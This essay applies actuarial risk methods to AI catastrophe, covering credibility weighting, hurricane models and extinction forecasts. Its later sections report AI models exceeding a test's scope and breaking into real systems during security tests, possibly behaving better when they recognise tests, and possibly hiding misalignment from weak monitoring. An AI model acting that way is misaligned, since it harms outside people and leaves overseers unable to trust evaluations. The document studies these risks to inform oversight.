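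The technology moved faster than the research. Nobody mentioned ChatGPT in the survey, which ran from January to April 2023, but almost everyone raised it in the interviews between March and June. Ingram's *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)* reports that by summer 2025 about 80% of respondents to an SOA survey used AI, though most used it for less than five hours a week.

The profession has mostly responded by applying its existing rules. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Regulatory response to data science review* refers members to the updated TAS 100 and the guidance on models. *From bias to black boxes*, a paper on the risks of AI in actuarial work, discusses problems with explaining, reproducing and validating results, but is not intended to replace current standards.

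The Financial Reporting Council's 2024 guidance confirms that TAS 100 covers AI when it serves as a model in technical actuarial work. An actuary who can't understand the system by reading its code may use other techniques, such as analysing which inputs led to a particular result, but should bear in mind their limits. If the actuary still can't understand the system, they may be unable to comply with TAS 100 and may need to reconsider whether the model is fit for purpose. ASOP 56 is more permissive when someone else built the system, since an actuary with limited understanding can disclose the reliance and still use the model.

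Generative AI creates a further difficulty because it may answer the same question differently each time. Most older actuarial controls assume that models are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same output, so a reviewer can rerun the calculation and compare. On 1 December 2026, the Society of Actuaries (2026) announced the first report of the Foresight Project, a study of AI and the profession by its research institute and MIT FutureTech. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the study found governance frameworks built for deterministic models were straining under generative AI. The research was exploratory, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

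In a bulletin for actuaries, the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) suggests a useful test, which is to ask what evidence "beyond the AI output itself" the team can offer a regulator who asks why a result should be trusted.

AI risk assessors would often face this question, because they would probably use AI to examine other AI systems. Suppose one AI system reads 100,000 records of another's behaviour and reports that none is dangerous. The assessor checks a random sample of 500 records by hand and agrees with every verdict. Even if the first system had missed 20 dangerous records, there would be about a 90% chance that the sample contained none of them.

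## How actuaries estimate losses that have rarely or never happened

A run of years without losses is weak evidence that a loss will never happen, just as a sample of 500 records with no misbehavior is weak evidence that a system never misbehaves. Actuaries can make better estimates by using the records of similar risks or by simulating events that nobody has yet seen. Both methods depend on evidence from outside the risk's own loss history.

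### Counting event-free years

The calculation for 300 clean trials of an AI model, in the sample exam question, also works for years without a loss. If the chance of the loss is p every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound after n quiet years:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Quiet years | Upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
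| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

Five quiet years therefore rule out only annual chances above about 45%. The 0.5% in the last row is the European solvency standard. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) explains that European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years. Showing by counting that such a loss is no more likely than that would take 598 quiet years, and no modern insurer has records that long. Nuclear facilities must cope with hazards expected once in 10,000 years, for which the same test would take about 30,000 quiet years.

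After five years without a loss, the true chance of one could be 40% or one in a million. The record provides little evidence for choosing between them, so the bound should not be read as an estimate.

An actuary can gather years of evidence faster by observing many risks at once. If 120 factories each go five years without a serious fire, they provide 600 factory-years of evidence, enough to put the average annual chance of a serious fire below 0.5%. But this works only if losses at different factories are independent. If all 120 stand on the same stretch of coast, one hurricane could hit them all, so the insurer has only five years of evidence about hurricanes.

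### Borrowing from similar risks

A factory with no fires in five years doesn't have a zero chance of fire, and its insurer would be foolish to charge for a 45% chance. Actuaries combine the factory's own record with what they know about other factories:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × outside rate, where Z = n/(n + k)

Z is the credibility of the factory's record, a weight from 0 to 1, and n is the number of years in the record. The constant k is the average year-to-year variance in a single factory's results, which comes from luck, divided by the variance of the true rates across factories. If the true rates are nearly identical, k is large, because an unusual record is probably luck. If they differ a lot, k is small, and the insurer should give each factory's record more weight. When n equals k, the factory's record gets half the weight.

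Suppose 2% of factories have a serious fire in a given year, and the true chance varies between factories with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The variance between factories is 0.01², or 0.0001. The average variance within a factory, for an event that either happens or doesn't, is 0.0195. Dividing the variance within factories by the variance between them gives a k of 195 years.

After five years without a fire, Z is 5/200, or 2.5%. The estimate is 2.5% of the factory's own rate of zero plus 97.5% of the 2% outside rate, or 1.95%. With one fire in those five years, the factory's own rate would be 20%, but the estimate would rise only to 2.45%.

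With so short a record, the estimate depends almost entirely on the outside rate, so any error in that rate carries over almost in full. If the insurer had mistakenly used an outside rate of 0.2% with the same k, its estimate after five quiet years would have been 0.195%, also ten times too low. For an event that has never happened to anyone, nobody has an outside rate, but the formula still gives that rate nearly all the weight.

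Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied the method to driverless cars, a new technology with a short record. The data covered 648 crashes involving Waymo's cars in four American cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Here n is millions of miles, and the outside rate is the four-city average of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

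| City | Miles (millions) | Own crash rate | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a k of about 56 million miles. Austin had the worst record, but its cars had driven so few miles that the method treats most of the excess as chance and gives the city almost the same rate as Los Angeles.

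The formula assumes that the risk stays constant while the record builds up. Human drivers as a group change slowly, but Jang points out that each software release can change the risk suddenly. Miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence about the new one. Treating each version as a separate risk solves that problem but leaves little data on each.

Jang also estimated rates for cities where Waymo had no usable record, using a statistical measure of how closely their streets resemble those of the four cities. For Miami, the middle estimate was 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold range. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were far below the rate in any of the four cities, probably because they leave out the effect of the software version involved in most of the recorded crashes, which the model treats as raising the rate about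 sixfold. An insurer who based its price on the middle estimate would be assuming that the next version was much safer.

When Jang left out each city in turn and predicted it from the others, models that allowed for differences between cities did far better than a single average. The elaborate measure of similarity did not detectably improve the predictions. Jang calculated that about twelve cities would be needed to tell whether the measure helps.

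### How a catastrophe model works

Averaging past claims works badly for hurricanes, because the worst ones are rare and each hits many policyholders at once. Insurers instead use catastrophe models, usually from specialist firms, and actuaries who rely on them are subject to professional standards on using other people's models.

A catastrophe model has four modules. The hazard module generates thousands of possible storms, each with a yearly probability of occurring and a map of wind speeds. Modellers study where past storms came ashore, how intense and large they were, and how fast they moved, then combine these features in new ways. The exposure module lists the insured buildings, with their locations, values and construction. The vulnerability module converts the wind speed at each building into damage, using engineering studies and past claims. The financial module applies deductibles,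 policy limits and reinsurance to calculate what the insurer pays.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses on one stretch of coast. Each house is worth $300,000, and its owner pays the first $6,000 of any damage. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that only three storms are possible, that at most one strikes in a year, and that it damages every house equally.

| Storm | Yearly chance | Damage as share of value | Insurer pays per house | Total loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
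|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 3% | $3,000 | $30m | 12.4% |
| Strong | 2% | 12% | $30,000 | $300m | 2.4% |
| Extreme | 0.4% | 42% | $120,000 | $1.2bn | 0.4% |

The last column is the exceedance curve, the chance that a year's losses reach each level. Each figure adds up the yearly chances of all the storms that cost at least that much. The average loss is $13.8m a year, about a third of it from the extreme storm.

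Under the one-in-200 standard, the insurer needs enough capital that its losses exceed it in no more than 0.5% of years. In this example $300m is enough, because only the extreme storm costs more and its chance is 0.4% a year. If that chance were 0.6%, the insurer would need $1.2bn. A real model includes so many storms that the curve has no jump this large, but the required capital still depends on the estimated chances of storms that few people have seen.

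Records of American hurricanes go back to 1851. Even if the extreme storm had never struck this coast in that time, the count alone would be consistent with any annual chance up to about 1.7%, so modellers couldn't use it to distinguish 0.4% from 0.6%. They get a more precise figure by breaking the extreme storm into parts. Other coasts have had storms as intense, this coast has had storms on the same track, and engineers have seen what such winds do to similar roofs. The method works when people have observed the parts often and understand how they combine.

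### How well the models have performed

Few insurers paid much attention to catastrophe models until Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. Hurricane Hugo in 1989, previously the costliest for American insurers, had cost them about $4bn. As Andrew struck, the modelling firm AIR told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13bn, which many of them found hard to believe. Insured losses came to about $15.5bn, and about eleven insurers failed. Insurers' claims records came from quieter decades, when far fewer people lived on the Florida coast, but a model could estimate the losses if an old storm hit the houses standing in 1992.

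The models did worse with Hurricane Katrina in 2005. On the day it came ashore in Louisiana, estimates from three leading firms ran from $9bn to $26bn. Insurers eventually paid about $41bn, excluding the federal flood programme. Much of the error arose because the models did not properly represent the failure of the levees that protected New Orleans. The hazard module was missing one of the ways a hurricane can cause damage, so better wind data would not have fixed the problem.

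Seventeen years later the firms still disagreed widely. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022, CoreLogic estimated insured losses from wind and storm surge at $28bn to $47bn, Verisk (the former AIR) at $42bn to $57bn, Karen Clark & Company at about $63bn, and RMS at $53bn to $74bn. The firms didn't all count the same things, which explains part of the spread. The reinsurer Swiss Re later put the cost at $50bn to $65bn.

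All these estimates came after the storm had formed, when its track and strength were largely known. They test the exposure and vulnerability modules but not the hazard module's yearly probabilities, which determine the one-in-200 loss.

Those chances are much harder to check. In 2006 RMS consulted a small panel of hurricane scientists and replaced the long-run average rate of storms with a forecast for the next five years. This raised expected losses in Florida and along the Gulf coast by about 40%. No hurricane of category 3 or above then hit the American mainland for eleven full seasons.

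After eleven seasons without a major hurricane strike, both the forecast and the long-run average looked much too high. Historically, a major hurricane has struck the mainland in roughly two years out of five. At that rate, any particular run of eleven seasons has less than a 0.5% chance of passing without a strike. An actuary who used only those seasons would have put the upper bound on the chance of a strike at 24% a year. Major hurricanes then struck in seven of the eight seasons from 2017 to 2024. Either the risk changes over time or chance alone can produce a misleading record for more than a decade, and insurers have to set prices without knowing which is true.

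Cyber modellers have far less evidence to work with. Hurricanes follow physical laws however people prepare for them, but attackers look for whatever their targets have left undefended. Terrorism insurers have the same difficulty and often estimate the cost of a specified attack without estimating its probability. In 2017 Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm Cyence estimated the economic cost of an extreme failure of cloud computing services. Their average was $53bn, but the range ran from $15bn to $121bn even though they had specified the scenario themselves.

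Cyber models had a partial test in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated insured losses at $400m to $1.5bn. The top of that range was almost four times the bottom, even though the cause and timing of the failure were known. A cyber catastrophe large enough to threaten the insurance industry still hasn't happened, so actuaries can't check the far end of a cyber exceedance curve against an actual loss.

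### How Florida reviews hurricane models

After Hurricane Andrew, insurers in Florida wanted to justify higher premiums with models whose workings neither they nor the state's regulators could see. In 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models were reliable enough. One of its purposes was "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals", according to its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025). The commission reviews a model once, so that insurers and regulators don't have to argue about the science each time an insurer asks to change premiums.

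The law reserves three of the panel's twelve seats for actuaries and one each for experts in statistics, meteorology, computer system design, insurance finance and structural engineering. The state's consumer advocate for insurance and officials who run the public insurance and emergency bodies also have seats.

A firm that wants approval submits its model with detailed documents and certificates signed by experts in each discipline. The commission identifies gaps, and a professional team then inspects the model at the firm's offices. In November 2025 the team had eleven members covering meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial work and computing. The firm makes any corrections and presents the model to the commission, whose members vote one by one in public.

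The standards cover each part of the model. Modellers must show how they chose the storms and their yearly rates, derived the damage curves and applied deductibles. They must also compare the model's output with losses from known hurricanes, vary the inputs to see which ones affect the results most, and provide points on the exceedance curve. The 2025 version includes standards on using artificial intelligence to build the models.

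Firms compete on their methods, so they had reason to keep them secret. To get firms to show the commission everything, the legislature exempted trade secrets from Florida's laws on public records and open meetings. Members can discuss secret details in a closed session but can't make decisions there. The public has to trust the commission on those details, which the commission can examine for itself.

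Approval covers one version of a model and eventually expires. The commission revises its standards every two years. An insurer may keep using a model for 120 days after its approval expires. Insurers may not modify an approved model when they use it to justify their premiums. This prevents them from adjusting the storm frequencies until the model supports the premium they want, but also from correcting faults they find.

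Between the 1990s and November 2025, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology approved models from nine organisations, six of them under the 2023 standards. Each of the four firms that disagreed about Hurricane Ian had a model approved under the 2019 standards. Approval therefore means that a model is defensible, much as an actuary can call any reserve within a range reasonable. An insurer can still choose whichever approved model suits it.

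The commission also depends on the state to fill its seats. In November 2025, five of the twelve were vacant, including those for meteorology, statistics and computer systems. Florida's chief financial officer fills all five of those seats, and the appointees' terms end when the officer's does. The professional team still had specialists in those three fields, but its members don't vote.

### Planetary Solvency

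Actuaries have also tried to assess a catastrophe with no outside rate and no complete model. In January 2025, the IFoA and the University of Exeter published Planetary Solvency, a report by Trust and colleagues. It treats the natural systems that supply food, water and a stable climate as something like an insurer's capital. "Planetary insolvency" would mean losing enough of those systems to severely disrupt society.

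Trust and colleagues applied a procedure that risk committees use in financial firms to existing climate science. The committee decides which outcomes it wants to avoid, sets a limit for each, judges the present position and the likely trend, and reports both on a coloured dashboard. The report adds ten rules, called the RESILIENCE principles, including examining the worst cases, allowing for tipping points and rewarding people who report risks. It calls for an independent body to publish an assessment every year, with no government veto over the contents.

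To rate the dangers, they drew up a scale of impacts:

| Rating | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | at least 1% | over 80 million | below 1.5°C |
| Severe | at least 5% | over 400 million | 1.5°C, after exceeding it |
| Decimation | at least 10% | over 800 million | up to 2°C |
| Catastrophic | at least 25% | over 2 billion | 2°C or more |
| Extreme | at least 50% | over 4 billion | 3°C or more |

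They paired this with a likelihood scale in which "possible" means 40–60%, "likely" 60–90% and "highly likely" at least 90%. They judged catastrophic warming before 2050 highly likely and extreme warming possible to likely.

Taken literally, that implies at least a 40% chance of 3°C of warming by 2050. The report puts current warming at about 1.3°C and the recent rate at 0.26°C per decade. Reaching 3°C by 2050 would require about 0.7°C per decade, more than two and a half times the recent rate. The report predicts that warming will accelerate, but it doesn't show how the 40% figure was calculated from that acceleration.

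The best-known economic figure, a 50% loss of GDP between 2070 and 2090, comes from an earlier paper in the same series. That paper was a response to forecasts that seemed absurdly mild. According to slides on actuaries.ie (2024), British investors estimated that a "hot house" world would cut their yearly returns by one percentage point or less. Published estimates of the damage from 3°C of warming by 2100 ranged from 2% to 44% of GDP, and some other methods gave up to 63%. The lowest estimates left out tipping points, migration and conflict, and assumed that heat would barely affect most of the economy.

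IFoA's *The Emperor’s New Climate Scenarios* recommends reverse stress testing, in which an analyst starts from ruin and works backwards. For climate, this can mean assuming a temperature at which the economy fails completely and drawing a damage curve from there back to the present. The estimated loss at lower temperatures then depends mostly on the choice of curve. For example, losses might follow an S-shaped curve, loss = 1/(1 + e^(−2(T − m))), where T is the warming in degrees and m is the warming at which half of GDP disappears. Warming of 3°C then costs 50% of GDP if m is 3°C, but less than 2% if m is 5°C.

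Insurers use reverse stress tests to find out what could bankrupt them. The assumption does no harm for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when people read the result as a forecast. In its press release, the IFoA (2025) warned that the economy "could face" a 50% loss, but it also quoted the lead author, Sandy Trust, as saying the method "shows" such a contraction unless the world changes course.

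The death figures caused more confusion, because campaigners began to say that actuaries had predicted four billion deaths from 3°C of warming. One campaigner has said that a court accepted this as an agreed fact. In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), the geographer David Armstrong McKay traced the number to the report's scale of impacts, which was labelled as illustrative and "not a prediction or central scenario". One of the report's authors confirmed to him that the number was not based on any specific analysis. The report's dashboard left out deaths because so little research existed. McKay accepts that nobody can rule out a catastrophe on that scale, but objects to presenting a hypothetical worst case as a finding.

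The dashboard's latest estimate, a 19% loss of GDP by 2050, has since lost its support too. The same percentage appears in *38 trillion dollars in damages each year*, which the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published to announce a study. The study's authors retracted it in December 2025 after other researchers found problems, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Central banks had just used the study to update their climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. The Potsdam authors' revised analysis still finds that the damage exceeds the cost of preventing it. The 50% figure doesn't depend on the retracted study.

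Trust and colleagues argue that a prudent government would start from the highest estimate of economic loss and lower it only when evidence showed it was too high. An appointed actuary who set a reserve that way could end up having to call it excessive. A government that did the same for climate, pandemics and war would also struggle to decide which to fund first. Trust and colleagues can reply that the mistakes aren't symmetrical, since a country can reverse unnecessary spending but can't refreeze an ice sheet. This is a good reason to spend more on prevention than the average forecast suggests, but it doesn't make the highest forecast more likely to be true.

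Their comparison of safety standards is more persuasive, because it needs no estimate of GDP or deaths. Regulators want an insurer's chance of failing in any year to be no more than 0.5%. Widely used carbon budgets, the amounts that countries can still emit, give only about a 50% chance of staying within the temperature target. The first figure is a yearly chance of bankruptcy and the second is the chance of meeting a target, but an actuary can reasonably ask why governments accept a much higher chance of failure for the larger risk.

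The later work in the series is somewhat more cautious about economic losses. The main economic scenario in the IFoA's *Underestimates in global warming pose greater climate and financial risks* (2026) is a 15–20% fall in global GDP over five years. The scenario comes from a British forum on climate and financial risk, which suggested that firms could treat such a shock as plausible. Nobody gave it a yearly probability, so an insurer couldn't place it on an exceedance curve.

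## How far actuarial methods can estimate AI catastrophe

To put an AI catastrophe on an exceedance curve, an assessor has to estimate what it would cost and how likely it is in a given year. The cost is usually easier to estimate. If an attack shuts a country's hospitals for a week, the damage is much the same whether or not an AI system helped the attackers, so an insurer can draw on what it knows about other shutdowns. To estimate the likelihood, assessors have had to break the catastrophe into steps, ask experts, or argue from tests of the system.

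### Estimating a catastrophe step by step

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. The nuclear industry uses this method to trace paths to failure. An assessor using their version starts from features of the system, such as its abilities, specialist knowledge and the tools it can use, and asks what harm each could lead to. The assessor then traces the path from feature to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. The evidence comes from tests, inspection of the model's inner workings and experience with comparable systems.

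For each path, the assessor writes down the assumptions and picks a band for likelihood and another for severity. A workbook combines the bands into a report card. Each band may cover a factor of ten, because Wisakanto and colleagues don't think anyone can derive precise probabilities for risks with so little history.

Estimating risk from the failure rates of a system's parts works less well for AI than for machinery. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, find out how often each fails and combine the rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. An AI system might also discover new ways to fail, which a generator can't do. Estimates for AI therefore rely heavily on the assessor's judgement, and the main benefit of the method is that a reviewer can see where that judgement was used.

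SaferAI, a French non-profit, narrowed the problem to cyberattacks and published nine risk models of them in 2025. Each model divides one type of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Security specialists, and language models simulating them, judged how those quantities would change if an AI system reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks. A simulation then sampled repeatedly from their estimates to produce a distribution of losses. AI increased the estimated risk across the models, but in ways that varied by attack.

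Because the estimates depend on benchmark scores, an assessor can update them whenever a developer tests a new system, which is better than asking experts to start again each time. But experts still have to judge what a benchmark score implies about real break-ins, and a benchmark stops being informative once every new system gets close to full marks.

### How three uncertain inputs combine

Suppose an assessor expects 1,000 AI-assisted attacks of a certain type each year, with a 3% chance that each succeeds and $10m of damage per success. Multiplying these gives a yearly loss of $300m. The assessor is unsure of all three inputs and gives each a 90% range from about a third of the middle value to about three times it. The range for the number of attacks is 316 to 3,160.

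This calculation assumes that each input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be three times the middle estimate as a third of it. Each range spans a factor of ten, which is a width of 1 when measured in powers of ten. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined width is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73. The top of the range for the yearly loss is then about 54 times the bottom (10^1.73). If the errors always go in the same direction, the widths add up to 3, and the top is 1,000 times the bottom (10³).

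| Errors in the inputs | 90% range for the yearly loss | Top divided by bottom | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $41m to $2.2bn | 54 | $630m |
| Fully dependent | $9.5m to $9.5bn | 1,000 | $2.7bn |

The middle estimate is $300m in both rows, but the average is more than four times higher in the second because very large losses pull it up. An insurer has to charge at least the average. It could describe each input correctly but wrongly assume that the errors were independent, and so collect less than a quarter of what it needed.

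With AI, there is good reason to expect the inputs to be dependent. The system's hacking ability affects all three, since a better system attracts more attackers, helps more of them succeed and lets them do more damage. If the same few experts supplied all the inputs, they may have made the same mistake in each. Errors can also offset each other. If criminals use AI to make more attacks on smaller companies, each attack does less damage and the range narrows. A simulation that draws each input separately gives the narrower answer by default, so an assessor should have to justify drawing them that way.

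An estimate that spans a factor of 54 may still be precise enough to act on. An insurer with $5bn to spare could probably sell cover against the losses in the first row, though not against those in the second. But a range of only a factor of ten for each input is optimistic for a catastrophe that has never happened. If each input spans a factor of 100, the result spans a factor of about 2,900 when the errors are independent and a million when they are fully dependent.

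### The case against extinction probabilities

The best-known estimates of the chance of human extinction, the most extreme outcome, come from asking people. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Hardly anyone changed their mind, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

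The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by deriving the estimate from a theory both accept, or by having a good record with other forecasts.

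Insurers estimate risk from similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. For a driver, the class might be everyone who drives in the same city, and a different class might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much in predicting whether developers will build an AI system smarter than people, or whether people would lose control of it.

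Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past catastrophes. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. The extrapolation works because asteroid impacts are purely physical. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

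The forecaster's record doesn't help either, because it consists of other kinds of events. Even if it included rare disasters, scoring would barely penalize an otherwise accurate actuary for calling every one-in-a-million risk a 1% risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster came out ahead under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

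They suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. That may well be true of estimates from tournaments, but an assessor employed by a developer would be under pressure to give lower ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. Their argument is less convincing as a reason to leave likelihood out of policy, because a government that lets a developer release a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone has written it down. They would reply that the state needs a justification reasonable people can accept before it restricts anyone's freedom, and that a guess isn't one. But the people who would die in a catastrophe didn't agree to the risk, so a developer that exposes them to it also owes them a justification.

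### Thin data and missing data

Actuaries can fairly reply that they have long priced risks with little history. Jang's estimate of driverless-car crashes in Miami had a 250-fold range, but once Waymo's cars have driven there for a year or two, insurers can use the crash data to correct it. The first estimate only has to be accurate enough to keep the insurer solvent until it has claims data.

Some kinds of AI failure have begun to produce records like this. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%, which is narrower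 than many ranges insurers work with. The model had internet access and lacked its usual safeguards against hacking, so the figure isn't the rate for ordinary customers.

AI incidents are hard to count. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up there in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that nobody has reported yet, and they add an allowance for them. Choosing a denominator is also hard. Dividing four by 481 million would give a very low rate, but the company deliberately searched broadly, and most of those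 transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything.

With better records, an actuary could probably estimate the yearly cost of AI-assisted fraud or of AI agents damaging customers' systems. Each of these losses has a limit, and somebody survives to claim for it. If the estimate is wrong, the insurer learns this from the claims and raises its prices or stops selling the cover.

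Actuaries could not correct an estimate of extinction risk after the event, because no claims would follow and nobody would be alive to discover that the estimate had been too low. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than usual, because only survivors can examine it, and they will find no extinction however high the risk was. Even with a correct probability, an insurer could not work out how much to set aside, since nobody would be left to receive a payout.

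Astronomers extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, which happen for the same reasons. Extrapolating from small AI incidents to large ones might be reasonable for theft by criminals who use AI, because a large theft resembles a small one carried out on more computers. It is much riskier for loss of control, because an AI system capable of taking over a country might behave in ways that weaker systems never could.

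Some disasters fall between fraud and extinction in severity, and a society could survive them but few insurers could. People who want to insure AI tend to treat these disasters separately. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but it puts weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control in a separate category. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the federal government back catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders together. Such a disaster would give assessors a first data point with which to correct their estimates, but too late for the people who had relied on the earlier ones.

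### What a developer reports

Anthropic argues about catastrophic risk mainly by stating claims and giving evidence for them. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers February to July of that year. The longest argument in the report concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The report divides this argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company has thought of enough threats.

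Anthropic supports its judgment that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each line alone would lower the chance of hidden misalignment to 1 in 5, or odds of 4 to 1 against. If the four are independent, the odds become 256 to 1 against, a chance of about 0.4%. But if a misaligned model that hides its aims well enough to produce one of these results would produce all four, the chance stays at 20%.

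Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. Models might hide more ability than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and they might recognize tests more often than it thinks. The last would weaken several claims at once.

The results are ratings in words. The company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept the risk from AI that automates research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had reached the top of its best tests. It also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. An insurer's actuary who learned of a gap like that after signing an opinion might have had to amend it.

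### What METR could not rule out

In October 2026, the independent evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight because they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low, but they gave a different reason. They relied mostly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker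 than outsiders would suppose.

An appointed actuary might express a similar view by calling a reserve reasonable and reporting a significant risk of material adverse deviation, but would also have an upper limit for the range. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the middle estimate but doubted that the method could show how bad things might be, so they are closer to an actuary who issues a qualified opinion.

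If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough, the estimate goes out of date as they improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. These improvements are weakening the strongest reason for believing the estimate, and assessors may not notice how fast.

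METR's other reviews in 2026 show the same shift. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is weak evidence against a rare disaster.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the same model, or a weaker one, automating research. METR agreed because of evidence that had come out since the model's release, but would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no", the kind of mistake an actuary's reconciliation of the data should catch.

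By November the margin had shrunk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Anthropic gave METR access to its private records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it.

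Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of another AI incident, thinks these priorities should be reversed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that the risk is hard to bound confidently even for the next few months. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish new evidence before anyone tries to verify developers' claims. An actuarial opinion has some value to a reader who can't see the file, because other actuaries agree on what a competent file looks like. Without that agreement, the reader needs to see more of the evidence.

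### Changing systems and systems that recognise tests

A property insurer can usually assume that next year's houses will resemble this year's, but AI models change faster. Anthropic's report described the models it had on 15 July 2026. METR's review of the section on automated research came out sixteen weeks later, after Anthropic had released a newer model. An annual opinion works for liability claims that take years to settle, but for AI it would often describe systems that customers had stopped using.

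Unlike a house being surveyed, an AI model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model, and newer ones behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised more often that they were in a test. Only better training would justify a lower estimate of the danger.

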